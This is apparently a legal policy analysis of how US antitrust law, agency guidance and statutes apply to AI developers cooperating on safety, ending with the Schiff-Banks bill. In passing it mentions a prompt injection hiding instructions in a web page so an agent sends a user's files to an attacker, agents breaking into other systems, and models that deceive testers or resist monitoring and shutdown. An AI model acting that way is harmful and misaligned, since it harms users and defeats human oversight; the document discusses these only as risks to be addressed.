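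To request a business review letter, companies write to the head of the Antitrust Division and disclose everything relevant, including copies of their draft agreements and an account of any oral understandings. The Division can ask for more information and makes its own inquiries. Companies may rely only on a signed letter, not on an official's encouraging remarks at a meeting.

The Division considers only proposed conduct. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not get a letter about the safety work they had already begun by September 2026, but they could ask about a new step, such as testing one another's unreleased models. A letter also covers only the companies that join the request. If three developers obtained one and a fourth later joined their project, the fourth would have no assurance of its own.

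Applying for a business review letter is intrusive. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* asks companies that want a quick answer about an information exchange to submit a sample of everything they plan to exchange, their planned safeguards and any documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal. For a joint venture, it also asks for each participant's business plans from the previous two years for any product the venture will offer. A developer would give its candid internal documents to an antitrust enforcer, which may keep them and use them for any governmental purpose even if the developer withdraws the request.

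The Department of Justice says it usually gives companies that request a business review one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue if they go ahead. The second answer leaves companies no better off than before, even though they have given the Department their documents.

When the Department replies to a business review request, it makes both the request and its answer public. Within thirty days it adds the supporting information to a public file, which stays open for a year. Developers would not want that file to include a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. They can ask the Department to withhold material if they show good cause, and the disclosure policy has an exception for the national interest. They could therefore probably keep dangerous details secret, but not the existence of the project or its main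 terms.

A favorable business review letter states the Justice Department's intention only as of the day it is signed, and the Antitrust Division "remains completely free" to sue later. But according to the business review procedure, the Division has never brought a criminal case after such a letter when the companies had made full disclosure. That record may matter more to executives worried about prosecution than anything in the letter itself.

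If companies asking about a joint venture or an information exchange submit all the listed documents at the start, the Department aims to answer within 60 to 90 days, but it calls these times "targets, not deadlines". The Department generally took three to six months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

### FTC advisory opinions

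The FTC has a similar procedure. Its commissioners can give a formal opinion on proposed conduct if the question is either new and substantial or of significant public interest, and an agreement between rivals on AI safety could qualify on either ground. FTC staff can give opinions on other questions. The FTC publishes its answers. It ordinarily refuses hypothetical requests and requests about conduct already under investigation.

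The FTC's commissioners can rescind a formal advisory opinion at any time, but they promise not to proceed against a company for what it did in good faith while relying on the opinion, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told to. Neither an FTC staff opinion nor a business review letter carries that promise. The FTC cannot prosecute crimes, so a developer worried mainly about criminal liability would go to the Justice Department.

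Companies can't readily get assurances from both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Department, an agency that receives a request first clears it with the other to settle which of them will handle it.

### Letters on cyberattacks and the pandemic

The closest precedents concern cybersecurity. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research body for the electricity industry, proposed a program in which energy companies would exchange information about protecting their systems, including reports of threats and attacks as they happened. The Justice Department replied on 2 October that it did not intend to challenge the program. It relied on the companies' promise to discuss only security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation. It also thought the program might make security cheaper, which could benefit consumers.

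On 2 October 2014 the Department gave the same answer to CyberPoint, which planned a platform where subscribers, some of them competitors, would report attacks anonymously and compare remedies. The Department again relied on the technical nature of the information and on rules that would keep commercially sensitive matters off the platform.

A plan by AI developers to report ways around safeguards in models already on sale would closely resemble the plans in both letters. A plan covering unreleased models would resemble them less, because a developer that reports a flaw in its next model is discussing a future product. The electricity companies were protecting systems they used to run their business, and could easily promise not to discuss future products. The Department might still approve a plan covering unreleased models, with sensible limits on who sees the reports, but would have to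 go further than it did for either CyberPoint or the electricity companies.

During the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies showed they could answer quickly. On 24 March 2020 they promised to resolve requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On 4 April the Justice Department cleared a plan by five distributors of medical supplies to work with federal emergency officials to get protective equipment where it was most needed. In July it cleared Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The Department had set up an expedited procedure once before, for hurricanes, according to its *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews*.

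The Antitrust Division issued nine letters in 2020, although it had received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019, so slow answers are at least partly a matter of priorities. But the pandemic cases were easier than some AI cases would be. The companies wanted to supply more of something during a shortage, federal agencies were closely involved, and nobody doubted that there was an emergency. Officials reviewing a joint test of two unreleased models would first have to understand what the testers could learn. Morrison Foerster also warns that the Division now has fewer staff and may take longer than six months.

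### No known request from an AI developer

AI developers could not have obtained a business review letter for most of the period in which they have worried about antitrust. The Justice Department's program was inactive from early 2021 until 8 July 2026, when Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced its return and gave companies what Morrison Foerster calls an "open invitation" to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, while the program was inactive, so it would be unfair to treat their failure to request a letter as a sign that their antitrust fears were insincere. However, the FTC's advisory opinion procedure was still in its rules at the time.

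Developers have had less excuse since July for not requesting a letter on safety cooperation, yet none has publicly done so. One may have asked privately. The Department publishes requests only when it replies, and a request that arrived in late summer could easily still be pending. The companies have instead asked for a broad exemption, as Law360 reported.

The *Buist* lawsuit, filed in September, gives developers a reason for caution. A request about slowing development would become public, and the plaintiffs would quote it as evidence that the companies had such a plan. A request about sharing security flaws carries much less of that risk, because sharing them does not slow development.

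No one has yet tested the claim that the agencies cannot supply enough certainty. The joint response to distillation that the Frontier Model Forum had avoided discussing would be a good test. Its members could ask the Department whether they may share suspected copiers' account details and network origins and compare detection methods, if each company decides alone whom to cut off. The Department would probably approve, given what it told CyberPoint. If they also asked about jointly refusing service to a suspected copier, it might decline to answer or object to that part. Either way, the members would know more than they did in June.

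### The guidelines of 2000 and their withdrawal

Unlike letters, which help only the companies that request them, guidelines can reassure every company at once. For 24 years, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* explained how the Justice Department and the FTC would analyze joint projects. They also contained the two safe harbors, for small collaborations and for research with enough independent rivals. Both safe harbors were statements of enforcement policy and had exceptions. As ICLE notes, the 20% safe harbor for small collaborations did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, those the agencies would challenge without a detailed study of the market, or those they would treat as mergers.

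The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, lists the official reasons. The agencies said that the guidelines did not reflect later case law, relied on outdated methods and on policy statements since withdrawn, and failed to address technologies such as AI. They also objected that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes".

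ICLE answers that the agencies were saying where they would spend their enforcement budget, not claiming to change the law, and that they don't need a statute to decide that small collaborations are a poor use of that budget. ICLE has the stronger argument. The complaint that the guidelines were old is fairer, but it was a reason to revise them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, argued at the time that guidance has to tell the public the agency's position so that businesses can plan.

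Under the Trump administration, the agencies began work on a replacement. On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry that asked which subjects and technologies new guidelines should cover. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said that month that effective enforcement requires clear rules. In April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said his team wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted companies not to break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration". The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July and do not appear to have issued new ones by early December.

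### What commenters wanted for AI safety

Five of the comments on the inquiry propose quite different safe harbors. All five would be part of agency guidance and would have no effect on private lawsuits.

| Commenter | Main safe harbors requested | Would they cover the largest AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Safety testing, technical standards, measures against misuse | Yes |
| CEI | AI safety and AI security in general | Yes |
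| ICLE | Technical information about threats; joint research up to a 25% market share | For threats, yes; for research, seldom |
| ITIF | Collaborations up to a 20% share; research with enough independent rivals; older, aggregated data | Seldom |
| a16z | Shared evaluation, information about misuse and attacks | No, if they have market power in a concentrated industry |

Abbott, who wrote for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, asked the agencies to say they ordinarily will not challenge standards work with objective technical and safety goals. He would allow developers to cooperate to keep models from producing dangerous content and to agree on how to classify incidents. He would exclude agreements on price or output, rules that shut out rivals without a technical reason, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need.

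The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) was the most specific about AI. It argued that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity deals with information such as threat signatures and network addresses, and does not adequately cover newer problems such as tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. CEI also wanted the safe harbor to include hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. That goes too far, because accuracy is an ordinary feature on which developers compete, and officials should not promise in advance not to challenge agreements about it.

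In Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), the firm better known as a16z wanted developers to be free to share lessons from attacks on their models and from incidents. But it would deny the safe harbor to companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, and suggested measuring concentration as the agencies do for mergers, by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Suppose, with invented figures, that five frontier developers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the market:

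30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

The agencies regard a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, so the leading developers could not use a16z's safe harbor together. The old guidelines would not help them much more. Even the two smallest of the five would have a combined share of 25%, above the old 20% limit. Two of them could have used the old safe harbor for research, since three independent rivals would remain. All five could not have used it unless the agencies counted foreign developers as rivals.

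Size limits on safe harbors make sense in most industries, because small companies can rarely harm competition by working together. But the AI companies with the most dangerous models also have the most market power, so a safe harbor that excluded them would miss most of the safety problem. Exclusion would not make their cooperation illegal, as a16z points out, but they would still have to defend it case by case under the rule of reason.

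ITIF discussed AI mostly in relation to pricing software and made no specific request about AI safety. It wanted the agencies to restore an older safe harbor for exchanges of information, as did one of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *The Prompt* (2026) in July. That policy, which began in health care, required that a third party collect the data, that the data be more than three months old, and that at least five companies contribute to each statistic. These conditions work for salary surveys, but a warning about an attack would be useless to other developers if it came three months late and contained only an average.

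Abbott's approach therefore suits AI safety best. It defines the safe harbor by the subject of the cooperation and then lists exclusions. ICLE does the same for technical information about cyber threats, which it would protect regardless of the companies' market share. None of the five asked for a safe harbor for a coordinated slowdown. Abbott's exclusion for output agreements would rule that out, and a16z would continue to treat exchanges about future innovation plans as "highly suspect".

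### Lawsuits that guidance cannot prevent

The main objection to relying on the agencies is that they can promise only that they themselves will not sue. Subscribers could still sue over a joint testing project that the Justice Department had approved.

There is some support for the usual reply that a judge would take the Department's view seriously. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), CBS argued that two organizations that license music for thousands of composers were fixing prices. Both operated under court-approved settlements with the Justice Department. The Supreme Court held that the settlements did not protect them from private suits, but it treated the government's careful scrutiny as a sign that the practice might have real benefits, and it declined to apply the per se rule. A business review letter would carry less weight than those settlements because no judge approves it and the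 Department often depends on what the companies choose to tell it. It might still help developers in a close dispute over which legal test applies.

How much help they would need depends on the sums involved. The hypothetical developer whose lawyer saw a 5% chance of paying $432 million stood to gain only $10 million from cooperating. Leaving legal fees aside, it would go ahead only if the chance of losing fell below

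$10 million ÷ $432 million ≈ 2.3%.

A favorable letter would therefore have to cut the lawyer's estimate by more than half. That is plausible if the main worry was that a judge would misunderstand an unfamiliar project, but less so if the worry was a real effect on subscribers. Either way, the letter can change only the likelihood of losing, not the damages or most of the cost of defending the suit.

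State attorneys general raise a similar problem. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as taking a more assertive and independent role, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that state enforcers have not always followed federal ones. In June 2019, a group of states sued to block T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, a rival phone company. The Justice Department approved the purchase with conditions the next month, but the states pressed on and the companies still had to go through a trial. The judge treated the views of federal officials as informative but not binding, and ruled against the states in 2020.

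The gap in protection probably matters little for reports of security flaws, because subscribers would have almost no damages to claim. A state attorney general would also have little to gain politically from punishing companies for warning each other about attacks. The gap matters more for tests of unreleased models, especially if a test delays a launch. Private suits are the most likely threat to a coordinated slowdown, and agency guidance would leave the companies exposed to the kind of suit that four subscribers have already filed.

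### Delay and changes of policy

With a wait of three to six months, a developer that asks about testing a particular model may get its answer after the model is on sale. It can avoid this by asking about a standing procedure instead. The Electric Power Research Institute did not ask for permission each time one company wanted to warn another. AI developers could likewise submit rules for all future joint tests, covering who takes part, what they may see and how long they may delay a launch. The Department would have to assess these rules only once, though it would find them harder to assess than a single test.

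Later officials can also disagree with earlier guidance. In 2015 the Justice Department told the IEEE, the engineering association that sets the standards for Wi-Fi, that it did not intend to challenge the association's new patent rules. In 2020, under another administration, the department sent a second letter that criticized how people were using the first and urged the IEEE to reconsider the rules, but it did not sue. The withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines affected many more companies and came with no transition period.

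The current officials may not stay long either. In mid-2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Not all of the officials are friendly to the companies, and Ferguson has questioned whether the companies are sincere about safety. But officials who oppose an exemption may still be willing to answer a narrow question, and this administration reopened the letter program.

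Agency guidance is easy to change, which is partly an advantage. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can amend or withdraw guidance that "has outlived its utility", whereas Congress might write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete. This argument is strong for AI because nobody knows what joint testing will involve in three years. How much a reversal would matter depends on the project. Two companies that spend a month testing each other's models will probably have finished before the policy changes. Companies that share information continuously can stop when the agencies tell them to, though private plaintiffs have four years to sue over earlier sharing. A company deciding whether to build an expensive joint laboratory has more reason to want permanent protection.

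### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

Most of the experts the Chamber consulted favored agency guidance over legislation. The Chamber draws on a standing panel that includes former senior officials of both agencies from seven administrations. Of the seven experts whose answers it published in November 2026, six rejected an exemption and the seventh would have accepted either an exemption or guidance. Four of the six wanted guidance, and two of those four named business review letters as a suitable form. Of the other two, one preferred direct regulation of AI and the other preferred a standard-setting organization.

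These answers are useful as arguments from people who know the agencies well, but weak as a measure of expert opinion. The Chamber gave neither names nor a total, and the two options it offered the experts were badly matched. The first was that no exemption is needed because existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. The second was that "an exemption or guidance" is needed, which combined two very different remedies. An expert who wanted guidance without an exemption could reasonably have picked either. One wrote that neither option fully captured their view, another that both were true, and a third chose the second option but only "in the form of guidance".

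Those who favored guidance also had limited enthusiasm for the agencies. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and opinions. Another thought a business review letter well suited to the problem but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". The question was about slowing the release of new capabilities, but none of them explained how guidance could make an unlawful slowdown lawful. The agencies could tell developers clearly where the limit is, but that might mean telling them that the Department will sue over a slowdown.

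## Protection under existing statutes

Congress has already limited antitrust liability for several kinds of cooperation that AI developers want. One statute on joint research and another on technical standards reduce liability for those who notify the government. A third gives companies a defense if the government sponsors and supervises their agreement, and a fourth exempts exchanges of information about cyberattacks. Unlike agency guidance, all four apply in lawsuits by private plaintiffs and states.

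These statutes offer developers different degrees of protection and oversight, as Miller argues existing avenues do. They cover most formal safety work but offer little protection for quick, informal warnings about dangers other than cyberattacks. Only the statute that requires government supervision could protect a coordinated slowdown.

### Joint research and testing

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint ventures in research, development and production. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and added production in 1993. The Act defines a joint venture broadly, to include the systematic study of observable facts, the testing of basic engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers that jointly studied how their models deceive testers would easily meet this definition.

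Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason, whether the suit is brought under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. The companies need not notify anyone to get this protection. It adds little for most safety testing, because courts would probably apply the rule of reason anyway, but it removes the small risk that a judge would condemn an unfamiliar project without examining its effects. The Act also requires judges to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. American developers could therefore argue that Chinese developers belong in the same market, which would make their own market share look smaller.

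If the companies notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. To qualify, the companies must write to the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming the participants and describing the project's aims. The government then publishes a short notice in general terms. The venture doesn't need approval, and the companies don't have to hand over the internal documents required for a business review letter. The agencies and other plaintiffs can still sue.

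Rival AI companies already use this procedure. MLCommons, the consortium that publishes joint benchmark results, has filed notifications under the Act since 2020. Abbott wants the agencies to build their new guidance for AI on the same framework.

The limit on damages could change a lawyer's advice. With treble damages, the hypothetical developer discussed earlier faced an expected loss of $21.6 million, more than the $10 million it stood to gain from cooperating. With actual damages, and leaving out interest and legal fees, the same 5% chance of losing and the same $144 million loss to subscribers give an expected loss of

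5% × $144 million = $7.2 million,

so it would go ahead. It would accept any chance of losing below about 6.9%, compared with 2.3% under treble damages.

The Act does not, however, protect everything that the participants in a joint venture might agree on. Its main exclusions are:

- exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need
- agreements to divide a market between competitors
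- restrictions on what participants produce or sell outside the venture
- restrictions on participants' other research, unless these are reasonably required to stop someone misusing what a partner contributed or what the venture discovered.

The last two exclusions cover a coordinated slowdown almost by definition, since its purpose is to restrict each company's own research and releases. They could also cover the hypothetical developer's promise to hold back a risky feature during the joint tests, which caused its subscribers' loss, because the exclusion for restrictions on sales makes no exception for those a project needs. A plaintiff would argue that the promise fell outside the Act and ask for treble damages. The companies could still defend the promise under ordinary antitrust law as ancillary to the tests, but they could not count on the Act's limit on damages. The Act is therefore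 most dependable for joint tests that delay nobody's product, where the companies' exposure to damages is already smallest.

### Standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the same two protections to organizations that write technical standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and an organization that notifies the agencies within 90 days of starting work on a standard is liable only for actual losses. Abbott thinks the principles behind the act "map naturally onto AI", where developers may need common testing methods, shared ways of attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and agreed categories for reporting incidents.

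Congress had in mind lawsuits like *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). In that case, an executive of the leading manufacturer of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped produce an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. After that decision, a nonprofit body that relied on volunteers from industry had reason to fear treble damages for what those volunteers did.

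The 2004 Act protects the standards organization but not the companies whose employees write the standard. Its definition of a standards organization expressly excludes participants, and its limit on damages does not help a company that took part in a violation and stood to benefit directly. These exclusions make sense after *Hydrolevel*, where a participant committed the abuse. But the frontier developers are the ones with the money to pay treble damages, and limiting the standards body's damages would do little to reassure their lawyers.

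To qualify, an organization must also follow procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. An established body such as the IEEE could write an AI safety standard under the Act, but a private club of the largest developers could not. The industry-wide body that Hassabis proposed would qualify only if smaller companies and other affected groups had a real part in its decisions. These conditions reduce the risk that large companies will write rules to suit themselves, but a consensus process with appeals often takes years, and a test for dangerous capabilities may be out of date by then.

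Developers who want to move faster could treat the design of a test as joint research and file notice of it under the older provisions. That would cover the companies themselves while they worked out how to measure a danger, but not a later agreement not to release models that fail the test.

### Agreements under government supervision

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It allows the president, or a delegated official, to bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense to any civil or criminal case under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. If the defense succeeds, the company owes no damages.

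The procedure has several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it.
2. An official invites companies to work out an agreement at meetings that the government announces in advance, chairs and records word for word, with the antitrust agencies represented.
3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
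4. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without an agreement could not achieve it either.

The agreement lasts for up to five years, and officials can renew it. The companies must keep records, and both antitrust agencies monitor them. If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted within the agreement's terms, and they lose the defense if the plaintiff shows that they acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

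Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is in force. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, but section 708 is one of a few with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, President Trump made the finding that section 708 requires, citing fragile supply chains and limited capacity in weapons production, and authorized the defense secretary to seek voluntary agreements with industry. The finding concerned problems such as a shortage of rocket motors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Officials would therefore almost certainly need a new finding for AI safety.

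AI safety would have to count as national defense. The current definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), includes military production, homeland security, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". An agreement to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids fits easily. An agreement about models that resist human control fits less clearly, though a president who thought such a model might attack infrastructure could probably justify counting it as national defense.

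Section 708 does not rule out an agreement to restrict output. A group of developers could in principle agree, under government supervision, to hold back models with a certain dangerous capability, and the defense would protect them from subscribers' suits. Section 708 is the only one of the four statutes that could cover a coordinated slowdown. But such an agreement would be unusual, because the weapons agreements are supposed to increase supply, and the medical agreements that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored during the pandemic were meant to get scarce equipment to the people who needed it. Customers challenging a slowdown would argue that Congress never meant section 708 to be used to restrict supply, and until a court ruled, it would be uncertain whether they were right.

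The pandemic also shows how slow section 708 can be. FEMA's main agreement took effect in August 2020, more than four months after the Justice Department had cleared the medical distributors' plan by letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA admitted that it may have had too few properly trained staff to manage its powers under the Act. An agency supervising AI developers would need people who understand both antitrust and frontier models.

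The larger obstacle is that companies cannot start the process themselves. Amodei wanted a waiver for conversations that the government would not have to join, but under section 708 an official chairs them. Law360 reported that the Trump administration has called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", so its attorney general seems unlikely to certify that a slowdown is necessary. Section 708 is of no use to advocates of an exemption while the president is unwilling, but the reason is the president's policy rather than a gap in the law. An exemption that worked without the president's consent would also remove the supervision that makes section 708 tolerable.

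### Cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains a true antitrust exemption. Private companies do not violate antitrust law if, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats, share defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a threat. The exemption extends to state antitrust law that is consistent with federal law. The companies need not notify anyone, sign a contract or include the government, so an engineer at one company can telephone an engineer at another. They must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

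The Act still forbids price fixing, market division and boycotts. It also does not permit exchanging customer lists, price or cost information, or "information regarding future competitive planning", which would include a launch date.

The Act covers some current AI risks, so Just Security's statement that it does not cover the current set is too broad. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI agent to send its user's private files to the attacker. Developers who warn each other about this trick are describing a method of defeating a security control, so the exemption protects them. It would also cover technical details of how OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, since other companies could use those details to defend themselves.

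The Act is poorly suited to dangers that come from what a model tells its user. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. A user who tricks a model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus has not stolen data or damaged a system in the ordinary sense. A developer could argue that the trick compromised the model's integrity, but a careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on that. If a company finds in its own tests that a model conceals its intentions, there may be no attacker and no cybersecurity threat.

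Distillation, the subject that the Frontier Model Forum avoided, is a harder case. If the copiers broke into accounts, warnings about the break-ins would be covered. If they opened accounts under false names and asked a great many questions, coverage is less clear, because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Developers would argue that a copier who uses thousands of fake accounts is not an ordinary consumer and is extracting confidential information. They might well be right, but the ban on exchanging customer lists would still make a lawyer cautious about sending a rival a list of suspicious accounts.

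### Where the gaps are

The table shows whether each statute could protect each of the four kinds of safety cooperation. "Yes" means that a company could probably rely on the statute if it followed the procedure.

| | Joint research act | Standards act | Section 708 | 2015 cyber act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threats and flaws** | Yes, under a written agreement | No | Yes, if the government sponsors it | Yes for cyber threats, doubtful for other dangers |
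| **Joint testing** | Yes, but not for promises to delay a release | No | Yes, if the government sponsors it | Only for work on cyber threats |
| **Common standards** | For research on how to test | Protects the standards body, not the companies | Yes, if the government sponsors it | No |
| **Coordinated slowdown** | No | No | Possibly, if the government sponsors it | No |
| **Protection** | Rule of reason; actual damages after notification | The same | Defense to the whole claim | Exemption |

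Existing statutes give good protection to joint testing of released models and to exchanges of information about hacking. For these activities, the fourth premise of the argument for an exemption is mostly wrong, because companies need only use the laws Congress has already passed.

Just Security argues that the notification procedure under the joint research act does not suit fast-moving research. Formal contracts will often be unhelpful or inappropriate, it says, so the procedure will generally not be available. This is correct when a researcher notices something alarming and wants to call an acquaintance at a rival company that afternoon, because the two have no written agreement to notify. Even the guarantee of the rule of reason may not apply, since it protects companies making or carrying out a contract.

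But companies can prepare for such calls. They could sign one standing agreement that lets named safety staff exchange findings on listed subjects, and file a single notice of it. A researcher could then call a counterpart the same day, as an engineer can under the 2015 act. Six large developers put this kind of arrangement in writing in the Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement. Companies would have to file another notice when a member joined, but could do so up to 90 days afterwards.

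A standing agreement would not help SpaceXAI or a startup outside the group until they joined, and it would not cover the researcher's discovery if nobody had thought to list the subject. The main gap is therefore urgent warnings to outsiders about dangers other than cyberattacks. A company risks little by sending such a warning, but its researchers have no rule simple enough to follow without asking a lawyer.

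Existing statutes leave a more serious gap for promises to delay a release. The joint research act excludes them, the 2015 act doesn't mention them, and section 708 depends on the president. Two developers that want a short pause to finish a joint test must rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine and risk treble damages. A new statute could reduce that risk without permitting a general slowdown.

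### Cybersecurity before and after 2015

Advocates of an exemption point to cybersecurity as proof that guidance is not enough. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said in a joint policy statement that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (quoted in Just Security). Congress still passed an exemption 20 months later. Just Security concludes that the statement had left too much uncertainty. It concedes that the exemption may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed, but says that it "dramatically improved clarity and certainty".

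The sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. The House of Representatives had already passed bills on sharing cyber threat information in 2012 and 2013, before the agencies issued their statement, so Congress was not simply reacting to the statement's failure. Antitrust was also a small part of the 2015 act. Companies worried that privacy and surveillance laws might forbid them to monitor their networks and share what they found, that customers might sue them, and that anything they told the government might become public. The act addressed all of these problems, so Congress would have had reason to pass most of it even if the 2014 statement had resolved every antitrust concern.

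Competitors were sharing threat information before the exemption existed. Banks set up a center to do so in 1999, and the electricity companies got their business review letter the next year. In May 2014, a month after the agencies' statement, two rival security companies, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, founded the Cyber Threat Alliance to exchange information about attacks. McAfee and Symantec, which competed with both, joined that September. These four companies did not need a statute to begin. The agencies' statement may have encouraged them, though the founders had probably started planning the alliance before it came out.

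A measure of how much companies shared with each other before and after December 2015 would be more useful than these examples, but the available government figures cover exchanges between participants and the government. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated program, begun in 2016 under the Act, through which companies and agencies send technical signs of attacks to the government and receive them in return. Its inspector general reported in 2020 that the number of participants and the volume of information had grown since then, but that few participants contributed anything and the quality was often too poor to be useful. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the volume had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One reason was that the department had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

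None of this shows that the antitrust exemption changed what companies did. The program's figures begin after the Act passed, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. They also cover only information sent through a government system, whereas fear of antitrust liability mainly affects exchanges between competitors, which can happen without the government. A sharp rise would have been hard to attribute to the exemption, because the same Act also created the program and protected participants from other kinds of lawsuit. But the exemption was in force throughout the two years of the 93% fall, so legal protection wasn't enough to keep information flowing through a program that participants found little reason to use.

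The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined whether agencies had met the Act's privacy requirements. Its 2018 report does not show whether companies had become less afraid of antitrust law.

The Act's recent lapses might provide a better test. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. If the legal protection matters a great deal, exchanges between companies should have dropped during the lapses and recovered afterwards. Information-sharing groups presumably have the records to check this. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups sent a letter in November 2026 urging Congress to renew the Act for ten years. They wrote that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal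 certainty CISA 2015 provides". The groups speak for companies that benefit from the protection, and Starks reports no figures to support their claim. Their persistence suggests that companies value the Act, but the letter does not separate the antitrust exemption from the Act's other protections.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it again. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech. The dispute does not concern antitrust. If the Act lapses, companies will keep its protection for what they have already shared, but ordinary antitrust law will govern new exchanges.

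Guidance can last longer than a statute, although supporters of a statute often say the opposite. The agencies kept their collaboration guidelines for 24 years, while the 2015 act was secure for only ten. Companies that rely on the act now have to track whether the Senate will extend it.

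## What new legislation would add

The Schiff-Banks bill would matter most for agreements to delay AI models, which are probably illegal now and which guidance cannot make legal. It would help less with warnings about dangers and with joint tests, because companies can probably do most of that already. A law requiring developers to test or hold back dangerous models would also delay models, without any agreement between rivals. Congress has not passed either kind of law.

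### The text of the bill

Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026, and one representative from each party introduced it in the House. Schiff and Banks, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, list six risks that companies could work together to reduce. In shortened form, they are the potential for AI to:

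- fall into the hands of certain foreign countries, through theft, distillation or secret development, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure so badly that security or public health suffers
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down
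- improve itself, or other AI, autonomously in a way that makes any of these outcomes substantially more likely
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the countries.

The countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Just Security. Ordinary product faults are not covered, so developers who worked together to reduce chatbots' false statements, as CEI wanted, would get no protection.

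The bill contains two exemptions. One would let companies exchange information about the listed risks and lend each other software, hardware, data or staff, which would cover most joint testing. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. Both require reducing a listed risk to be the companies' "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what they do serves any other purpose. Both would apply in private lawsuits, and under state antitrust law as far as it does not conflict with federal law.

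A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption for sharing does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. Schiff and Banks did not attach that list to the exemption for delays. The omission hardly matters for price fixing, since an agreement on prices does not delay or limit a model. It could matter for boycotts, because companies that jointly refuse a customer are limiting who may use their AI.

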